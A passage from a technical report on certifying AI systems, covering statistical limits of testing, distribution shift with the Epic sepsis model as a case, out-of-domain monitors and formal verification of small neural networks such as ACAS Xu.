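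Aviation regulators never verified such limits for software, although Levy and Perl treat aviation as proof that regulators can verify them for complex systems. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement excluded software faults, and they quote a forerunner of DO-178C, which explained that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed".

Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing could not have filled the gap. If someone starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand.

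A strong prior belief would shorten the test, but it needs evidence of its own. Suppose a developer's last ten products all met the target. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it too, which still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. They also considered building several versions of a program so that one could catch another's mistakes, but the benefit is limited because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

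British nuclear guidelines of the time were more practical. They didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. A drafter could similarly cap the reliability claimed for an AI model.

Computing has since become far cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. They wrote that faster computers make very long simulated tests possible, but that the weak point then becomes whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted.

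### What a shorter test has to assume

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variations of an image, and the runner-up scores form a perfect bell curve with an average six standard deviations below the threshold. The normal distribution then gives a failure rate of about 1 in a billion. But if 1 variation in 100,000 hits a blind spot and produces a confident error, a sample of 1,000 would miss the blind spot 99% of the time. The scores would still form a bell curve, and the calculated rate would be 10,000 times too low. Ruling out the blind spot by counting failures takes about 460,000 tests. The developer can use the curve to avoid those tests only by assuming that the tail has no blind spot.

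The assumption has some basis, because runner-up scores record near misses, which a count of failures leaves out, and a model that never comes close to an error is probably safer than one that often does. But 1,000 tests cannot establish the shape of the tail beyond their most extreme result.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how much the choice of curve matters. For each prompt in a set, they estimated the probability that a Claude model would give a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then plotted the ten riskiest prompts on a scale where extreme value theory predicts a straight line, fitted that line, and extended it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts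 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

They compared this line with a normal curve fitted to the whole sample on the same scale. Across their tests of the riskiest prompt, the normal curve underestimated the risk 72% of the time and the line 34% of the time. When they forecast what share of prompts would regularly draw out the harmful behaviour, the line was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven and the normal curve by a factor of 2,000 or more. RoMA fits its curve to different scores, so its errors may be smaller, but the result is a reason to distrust any normal curve far from the data.

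Jones and colleagues forecast sets at most 1,000 times larger than their samples, and both sets contained the same kind of prompt. Using 1,000 tests to forecast a failure rate of 1 in a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such forecasts come with no guarantee of accuracy and so fall short of certification. The forecasts seem better suited to refusing an exemption than to granting one. A forecast that a dangerous answer will appear within a month of release is reason enough to keep a model under the rule, even if the forecast might be wrong by a factor of ten.

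Other methods make each test more informative by making failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sampling its answers to a given prompt, and reweighting them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. For example, if an event takes six steps, and each has a one in ten chance given the step before, its probability is one in a million. The first method can miss harmful answers that the unsafe version doesn't give, and the second needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure.

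Testing the parts of a system separately may save little testing unless the parts fail independently. Suppose the shop's chatbot and a safety filter each pass all 4,605 of their tests, and harm occurs only if both fail. If they fail independently, multiplying the upper limits on their failure rates gives a limit of 1 in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that avoids this assumption by adding the tests together, which gives 4.6 / 9,210, or about 1 in 2,000.

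### Limits the three candidates could meet

The collision network could meet the strictest limit, at least in simulation. A simulated encounter with 100 decisions takes the network about 2.6 million operations, so 4.6 billion encounters take about 10^16, which a modern AI chip can do in minutes. Simulating the aircraft would take longer but is still feasible. If no encounter ended in failure, the test would support a limit of 1 failure in a billion simulated encounters. That limit would apply to real flight only as far as the simulator matched real pilots, sensors and traffic, and no one could check that match to one part in a billion. A proof covering every input would be stronger evidence about the network itself than sampling.

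For the sepsis alarm, each test is a real patient whose outcome doctors later learned. If the alarm missed 50 of 1,000 patients with sepsis, the regulator could be 99% confident that the true miss rate was below about 7%, or about 10% using Hoeffding's inequality. A limit of 1 in 10 is therefore realistic, but the alarm misses too many patients to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. Small groups need their own tests. If only 100 of the patients were taking drugs that suppress the immune system, and the alarm caught sepsis in all of them, the regulator could be 99% confident only that the true miss rate in that group was below about 4.5%.

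The chatbot could plausibly meet a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. A person grading one conversation a minute could check the required 4,603 in about 77 hours. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 770 hours, and 1 in a million would take 77,000. At 1,000 customers a day, the shop would also need more than 12 years to collect enough real conversations to test the one-in-a-million limit. Since harms that rare can still outweigh the chatbot's ordinary mistakes, restricting it to approved replies would do more to prevent harm than any number of tests the shop could run.

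## Testing behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Failure limits, calibration scores and conformal guarantees hold only for cases like those tested. If the shop starts selling medicines, these measures can't be used to predict how the chatbot will answer questions about doses.

Models often fail outside their domain because they have learned a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which are missing when no doctor has examined the patient yet.

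A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher on familiar inputs than one that doesn't, so choosing a model by that score can mean choosing the one that does badly on unfamiliar inputs. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape gave the right answer about 85% of the time, while its colour matched the answer in 98% of training cases but only 2% of later ones. A model free to use both reached nearly 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% on the later cases. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

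### Three kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts distribution shift by what changes. With x for the patient's measurements and y for whether the patient has sepsis, the three kinds are:

- Changed inputs, or covariate shift. The mix of measurements p(x) changes, but the risk for given measurements p(y|x) does not. For example, the alarm moves to a hospital with much older patients.
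- Changed frequencies, or label shift. Sepsis becomes more or less common, so p(y) changes, but septic patients look the same as before, so p(x|y) does not. For example, the alarm moves from a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis to one where 7% do.
- A changed relation between input and answer, or concept shift. The same measurements now imply a different answer, so p(y|x) changes. For example, doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis.

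Changed frequencies are the easiest to correct. Suppose the alarm gives a patient a 20% risk, or odds of 0.25. A rise in the sepsis rate from 2% to 7% multiplies the odds by (7/93) / (2/98), or about 3.7, so the correct risk is 48%. Without that correction, calibration can fail while accuracy still looks good. In a worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy drops modestly.

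The correction works only if nothing else has changed, but in real hospitals other things usually change too. A change in how common sepsis is would not by itself affect AUROC, which compares septic patients with the others regardless of how many are in each group. Yet University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which a widely used sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common. It also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

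Moving a model between hospital wards can also affect its performance. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that, in one hospital's data, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain some of that gap. Machine-learning models maintained their performance across the wards better than fixed-rule scores did.

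### A test procedure

For the sepsis alarm, a shift test could run as follows:

1. Keep whole hospitals out of training, along with the most recent year at the others. A random split of patients isn't enough, because the same laboratories and staff then appear in both halves.
2. Degrade the inputs by degrees. Delete one measurement, then two, then three, and find the point at which the alarm exceeds its failure limit.
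3. Change details that should not matter, such as the hour of a blood test, and count how many patients move to another risk category.
4. At each step, record missed cases, false alarms, ECE and AUROC, separately for each hospital and patient group.
5. Write an abstention rule, which specifies when the alarm must withhold its score and leave the decision to staff. Fix the rule before opening the held-out data, or the developer can adjust it to hide the worst cases.

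| | Collision network | Sepsis alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out | Encounters from another region's airspace | Whole hospitals and the latest year | Every question on one topic, such as damaged goods |
| Degrade | Growing errors in distance and bearing | More missing measurements | More spelling mistakes and slang |
| Change without changing the answer | Mirror-image encounters, which should get mirror-image advice | The hour of a blood test | The customer's name |
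| Abstain | Warn the pilot that there is no advice | Tell the nurse that there is no score | Pass the question to staff |

The number of hospitals limits the claim as much as the number of patients does. If the model passes at all ten randomly chosen hospitals, the arithmetic used for failure rates gives 99% confidence only that it would fail at fewer than 37% of similar hospitals. Getting that figure below 1% would take passes at 459 hospitals.

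### Confidence scores under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, and compared several methods of producing confidence scores. One was temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using a single number fitted on familiar data. Another was an ensemble, which averaged the answers of ten separately trained networks.

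Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the distortion grew. With temperature scaling, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across distorted sets of small photos was 0.049, but a quarter of the sets had an ECE of at least 0.180. Ensembles did better, with a median of 0.037 and a quarter of the sets at 0.110 or above. On advertising data with scrambled inputs, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no adjustment.

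Completely unfamiliar inputs were harder still. The team trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in 60 classes that the classifiers had never seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. A rule that let the model act alone at that level of confidence would have accepted all the wrong answers among them.

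### Equal scores, different behaviour

Chance in training, as well as shortcuts, can affect how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the number of people each patient infects per day minus 1/D, where D is the length of the illness in days. The growth rate is 0.2 whether each patient infects 0.3 people a day for ten days or 0.4 a day for five days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak 30% of the population is ill in the first and 15% in the second.

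A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary photos, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photos was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

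Medical models behaved similarly. Among ten copies of a model that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, two had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training and clearly different calibration on a fifth. The team also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury, using records from 703,782 patients. The versions scored within about two points of each other on a 100-point scale. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the scores fell and spread out. These changes to the records also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients.

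Small models can also perform unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. The team built 1,000 linear models, about the simplest kind, to predict eye pressure from genes. Across the models, performance on British patients had a correlation of only 0.135 with performance on patients of other backgrounds.

An exemption should therefore cover one trained model, not the training procedure that produced it, and a retrained copy needs its own tests. A drafter could also require the developer to train perhaps ten copies with different random seeds and test them all. If only some pass, the applicant's model passed partly by luck. One stress test also cannot replace another, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different tests were often only weakly related.

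### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The first version of its sepsis model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient data into a probability. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate: researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

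In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The NHLBI, a US government health institute, reports that the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of alerts were correct. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

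The gap had causes besides the new hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that arrived after a clinician had already intervened. Much of the gap may therefore come from a change in what counted as a correct prediction, which is a reason to include that definition in the certified domain. In its reply, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it can't change the AUROC.

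*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in tests at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is strong.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. All four had adjusted the model beforehand, but the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was still a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold certified at one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

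### Whether newer models hold up better

Newer image models are often better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, partly because they are underconfident on familiar ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on 97 altered versions of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. On ordinary photos, the recent models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older model with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. As the photos got harder, the recent models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which offset the underconfidence and lowered their ECE.

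Two errors that cancel out are a weak basis for an exemption, and correcting one can expose the other. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photos to 0.016, but it worsened the calibration of EVA, another recent model, on severely distorted photos. The pattern didn't carry over to medical images, where the type of network mattered more than how recent it was.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, measured the calibration of 420 models on eight tasks under real changes, such as new scanners, different tissue stains and other countries. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. However, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. A rule that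 limits ECE only inside the domain could therefore push developers towards models that are less well calibrated outside it. Separate limits for inside and outside the domain would be safer.

Specialised models have no clear advantage. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models pretrained on satellite images were worse calibrated on distorted satellite images than general-purpose models, in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. Different training methods may explain part of the gap. *SSA* (2025) suggests that small size doesn't help either. It trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to work out a linear function from examples. They did well on the range of functions used in training, but their errors grew sharply as the range widened.

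### Forecasting performance under shift

Accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts accuracy on shifted data, and in those cases a regulator could skip many of these tests. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes "accuracy on the line", a pattern common in image recognition. When many models' accuracy on familiar data is plotted against their accuracy on shifted data, the points fall close to a straight line. Someone who knows the line can estimate a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

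But fitting the line requires labelled data from the shifted setting, and the pattern can fail. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in how the answers are distributed across data sources, such as different hospitals. The size of the shift predicted accuracy for the worst-served group on shifted data, but accuracy for the worst-served group on familiar data didn't. A line drawn through good and bad models also doesn't separate models with nearly equal scores, such as the 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, and an exemption with a pass mark has to judge models near that mark.

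Another approach, which needs no labels, checks how often separately trained models agree on the new inputs, on the theory that they disagree more where they are more often wrong. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the model ranking predicted from agreement had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking on one shifted image set and 0.98 on another, even though calibration had broken down on both. But a ranking can be correct even if every estimate is 20 points too high, so this approach is more useful for choosing between models than for showing that one meets a limit. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates based only on the tested model's own outputs become less reliable under shift, and adds a second, broadly trained model as a check. For language models, ADeLe's forecasts of success also got worse on unseen benchmarks.

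### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since nobody can test every shift, a system needs a monitor that detects inputs outside the domain. No monitor can do this for every possible input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about learning such a detector and gives conditions under which one can be learned.

Any useful monitor has to accept most familiar inputs. If a new disease produces only measurements that the monitor accepts, the monitor will miss every patient who has it. A stricter monitor would accept fewer measurements, but a new disease could still produce only measurements within that smaller set. A claim that a monitor works must therefore include an assumption about which inputs it may receive.

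*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more optimistic conclusions. The strictest guarantee fixes in advance a number of training examples that is enough for every problem in a class. If that number can depend on the particular problem, several of the negative results become positive. This is encouraging for engineers but less useful to a regulator, who has to decide beforehand whether the developer collected enough examples.

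Common detectors also have a more practical fault. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of them treat uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, or rely on how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation. The sepsis alarm can give an uncertain score for an ordinary borderline patient and a confident one for a child, whom it was never meant to assess. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data do not remove the problem.

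Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous, so a monitor that stopped a robot in every new situation would make the robot much less useful. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) separates new situations that a robot can handle from those in which it fails, and tests whether a monitor can tell them apart.

Monitors can also become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor trained to predict how a robot would fail, so that the robot could, for example, stop or retry. In tests on a real robot, the monitor's accuracy was 171% higher than always guessing the most common failure on tasks it had seen, but 8% higher on new tasks.

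### What a certificate can claim

A defensible certificate names the shifts it covers and how severe they may be, gives a failure limit for each, and adds a monitor for departures from the domain. The monitor's mistakes then become part of the overall failure rate:

failure rate ≤ (1 − q) × a + q × m × c

Here q is the share of cases outside the domain, a is the failure limit inside the domain, m is the share of outside cases that the monitor misses, and c is the model's failure rate on those missed cases. If nobody has measured c, the safe assumption is 1.

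Suppose a is 1 in 1,000, 2% of cases are outside the domain and the monitor misses 5% of them. The limit is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 1, or about 1 in 500, twice the rate in the original tests. If q, the share of cases outside the domain, rises to 10%, the limit is about 1 in 170. The certificate therefore needs a cap on q, and someone has to check after release that the cap holds.

The 5% miss rate needs separate evidence. To show with 99% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of cases, it must catch all of 90 independent test cases for each named shift. The certificate can't cover unnamed shifts because their miss rates haven't been tested.

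False alarms are a problem too. If the monitor also rejects 5% of familiar cases, it sends 680 of every 10,000 cases to staff, and 490 of those are within the domain. Staff who see that most warnings are needless may start to ignore them.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues found that following this advice excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the site with the highest figure, an alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. A rule should count a withheld score as a miss unless staff have another way to find those patients in time, and should cap how often the model may abstain.

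A simple range check can serve as the monitor for the collision network, though it can't catch a faulty sensor that reports a plausible but wrong distance. The sepsis alarm needs local tests at each new hospital. The chatbot's developer can test spelling mistakes or a new product line, but can't list everything a customer might type. A certificate is therefore realistic only if the chatbot passes to staff every question that doesn't clearly match a topic the developer has tested.

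## Proving the behaviour of small networks

A sample of tests can always miss an input that causes a failure. For some networks, engineers can instead use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set.

### What a proof covers

A verification problem consists of a network f with fixed parameters, a set X of inputs and a property P. The claim to prove is:

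for every x in X, the output f(x) has property P

For the collision network, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead and less than a kilometre away, and P might be that the advice is not "clear of conflict". Distances and speeds can take any value within their ranges, so X contains infinitely many encounters and testing cannot cover them all.

A solver is a program that attempts the proof by searching X for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks P. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim. It may also run out of time before doing either. The claim is then unresolved, so a rule shouldn't count an unfinished search as a pass.

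### A proof by hand

Many of the networks in this field use ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does h2. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for h1 and h2 never both being positive. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating the range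 of outputs, though they work well in practice.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A solver can also split the inputs, for example by cutting the square of possible inputs into four quarters at 0.5. In two of the quarters, both inputs are in the same half of their range, so they differ by at most 0.5. Each unit is then at most 0.5, and y is at most 1. In the other two quarters, one input is never smaller than the other, so one unit is 0, the other is at most 1, and y is again at most 1. Interval bounds alone now prove the property. Halving each of the collision network's five inputs would give only 32 boxes, but a network that takes a small colour photo has 3,072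 inputs, and halving each of them would give 2^3,072 boxes. This is one reason networks with few inputs are easier to verify.

The stricter claim that y never exceeds 0.99 is false, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 1. But only one random input in 10,000 violates it, so 4,603 random tests, enough to support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, would find no counterexample 63% of the time.

Each ReLU unit can be on (positive) or off (zero), so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds on the units first. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off within the region under study, the solver doesn't need to split it into two cases. Splitting one unit also tightens the bounds on later units, which often fixes some of those as on or off too. Once the bounds for a case prove the property, the solver can skip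 all further splits within it. A proof after three splits covers up to 2^297 cases at once.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

The founding example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined 45 prototype networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The networks take up less than 3 MB, compared with more than 2 GB for the original table. Each has 300 ReLU units, while earlier solvers had handled only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 hidden units. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to show that the networks had no faults between the tested points.

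The solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU unit isn't linear, because its output bends at zero. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch step by step. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to resolve the mismatch. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, tighter bounds were often enough to determine whether each remaining unit was on or off.

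Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved for all |
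| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Advice is consistent in a given region, such as "strong right" when an aircraft approaches closely from the left | 1 for each | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and earlier advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

Proving Property 1 for the 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing. The solver made about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

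Proof time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, which means that every input within a distance δ of a chosen input gets the same advice. For one network and one chosen input, the proof took 6 seconds with δ at 0.01 and about four hours with δ at 0.1.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or C", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. One ReLU unit can check a clause:

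clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

This gives 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n clauses can output n only if some choice of letters satisfies them all. So a solver that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The theorem sets no size limit. It concerns the worst case, so solvers can still be fast on many useful networks, but a drafter can't assume that a proof will finish.

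### What solvers can handle now

VNN-COMP, a growing annual competition, runs solvers on shared problems using hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 11 teams and 24 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It combines fast bounds, calculated on graphics chips, with case splitting.

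The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three solvers settled all 186 of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Checking Property 1 took an average of more than two and a half hours per network in 2017, but the solver PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the 45 networks. Checking whether any input fails is much easier than measuring what share of inputs fail, which Exact Count timed out trying to do for networks of the same family.

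The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
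| Traffic sign classifiers with simplified (binary) parameters | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

For the image networks, the property is usually that small changes to the pixels of one photo don't change its label. A proof for VGG-16 therefore covers slight variations of one photo, while the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters. The shares also depend on how people chose the problems. The vision transformer and 100-category sets leave out problems that a simpler method could prove.

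A separate experiment in the same report gives a better estimate of how often solvers time out. Kaulen trained six image classifiers using a method meant to make them robust and provable, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. The solver timed out on 5% of them. Widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3% in one comparison and from 2.4% to 4.0% in another, but made no difference in a third.

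### Checking the solver

A solver can be wrong, and a false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. In the 2026 competition, the solver NeuralSAT lost points for 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN lost points for one such result. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report a property as proved when its search finds no violation, although its author acknowledges that this is not a sound proof.

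Only some problem sets can expose such mistakes. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. But the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT lost points for ten results on other sets. Two sets guard against undetected false proofs. One has answers known in advance, and the other has planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find.

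A regulator could also require the solver to produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that copies the solver's search. Each branch ends with a reason why no counterexample exists there. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the proof, could grow exponentially with the number of units. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

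Verification tools also need to be checked. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to build formally verified checkers for general-purpose logic solvers. The project found faults in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers that had reported "no solution" when one existed.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the network has the stated property, which may be the wrong one. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 ACAS Xu networks tested, and experts then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The failure of property 8, by contrast, exposed a real mismatch with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The solver could not distinguish these cases. A regulator should therefore agree the list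 of properties before the solver runs, or a developer could explain away any failures.

The list can also be incomplete. The 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks, which test whether an output always moves in one direction as an input rises. Solvers found a counterexample to every one. Even correct advice at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move.

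Rounding creates another gap, because many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, however many times the step is repeated, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. The order in which a chip adds numbers can therefore change the result. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues said that their safeguards did not guarantee correct answers. Before 2026, VNN-COMP allowed for rounding in a way that could in principle have led it to accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. Under the new rules, a counterexample settles a dispute only if it breaks the property exactly on a fixed reference program, but that program also rounds.

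*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network solvers cannot certify that the software that runs a network is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, that the network engineers analyse can differ from the one they run, for example in how it prepares its inputs. They define both in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

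A proof about a network doesn't cover its sensors. A robustness proof shows that a sensor error of up to δ can't change the network's advice at a given input. It doesn't cover larger errors, such as a broken sensor reporting a distance of five kilometres instead of one.

Some properties have no formula. Telling a customer to take two tablets may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a child, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of "harmful advice" that covers such differences. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show what researchers can prove instead. Their designers took sentences from two collections, one about harmful medical advice and one in which users ask whether they are talking to a machine. They generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert each rewording into a list of numbers, and found the smallest box containing the results. The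 solver checked whether a small network gave the right label everywhere in the box.

That property is precise but much narrower than "gives no harmful advice". Other rewordings may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample inside the box may also not match any real sentence, so the 662 violations don't show that the classifiers would mislabel 662 real messages.

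### Proofs of average performance

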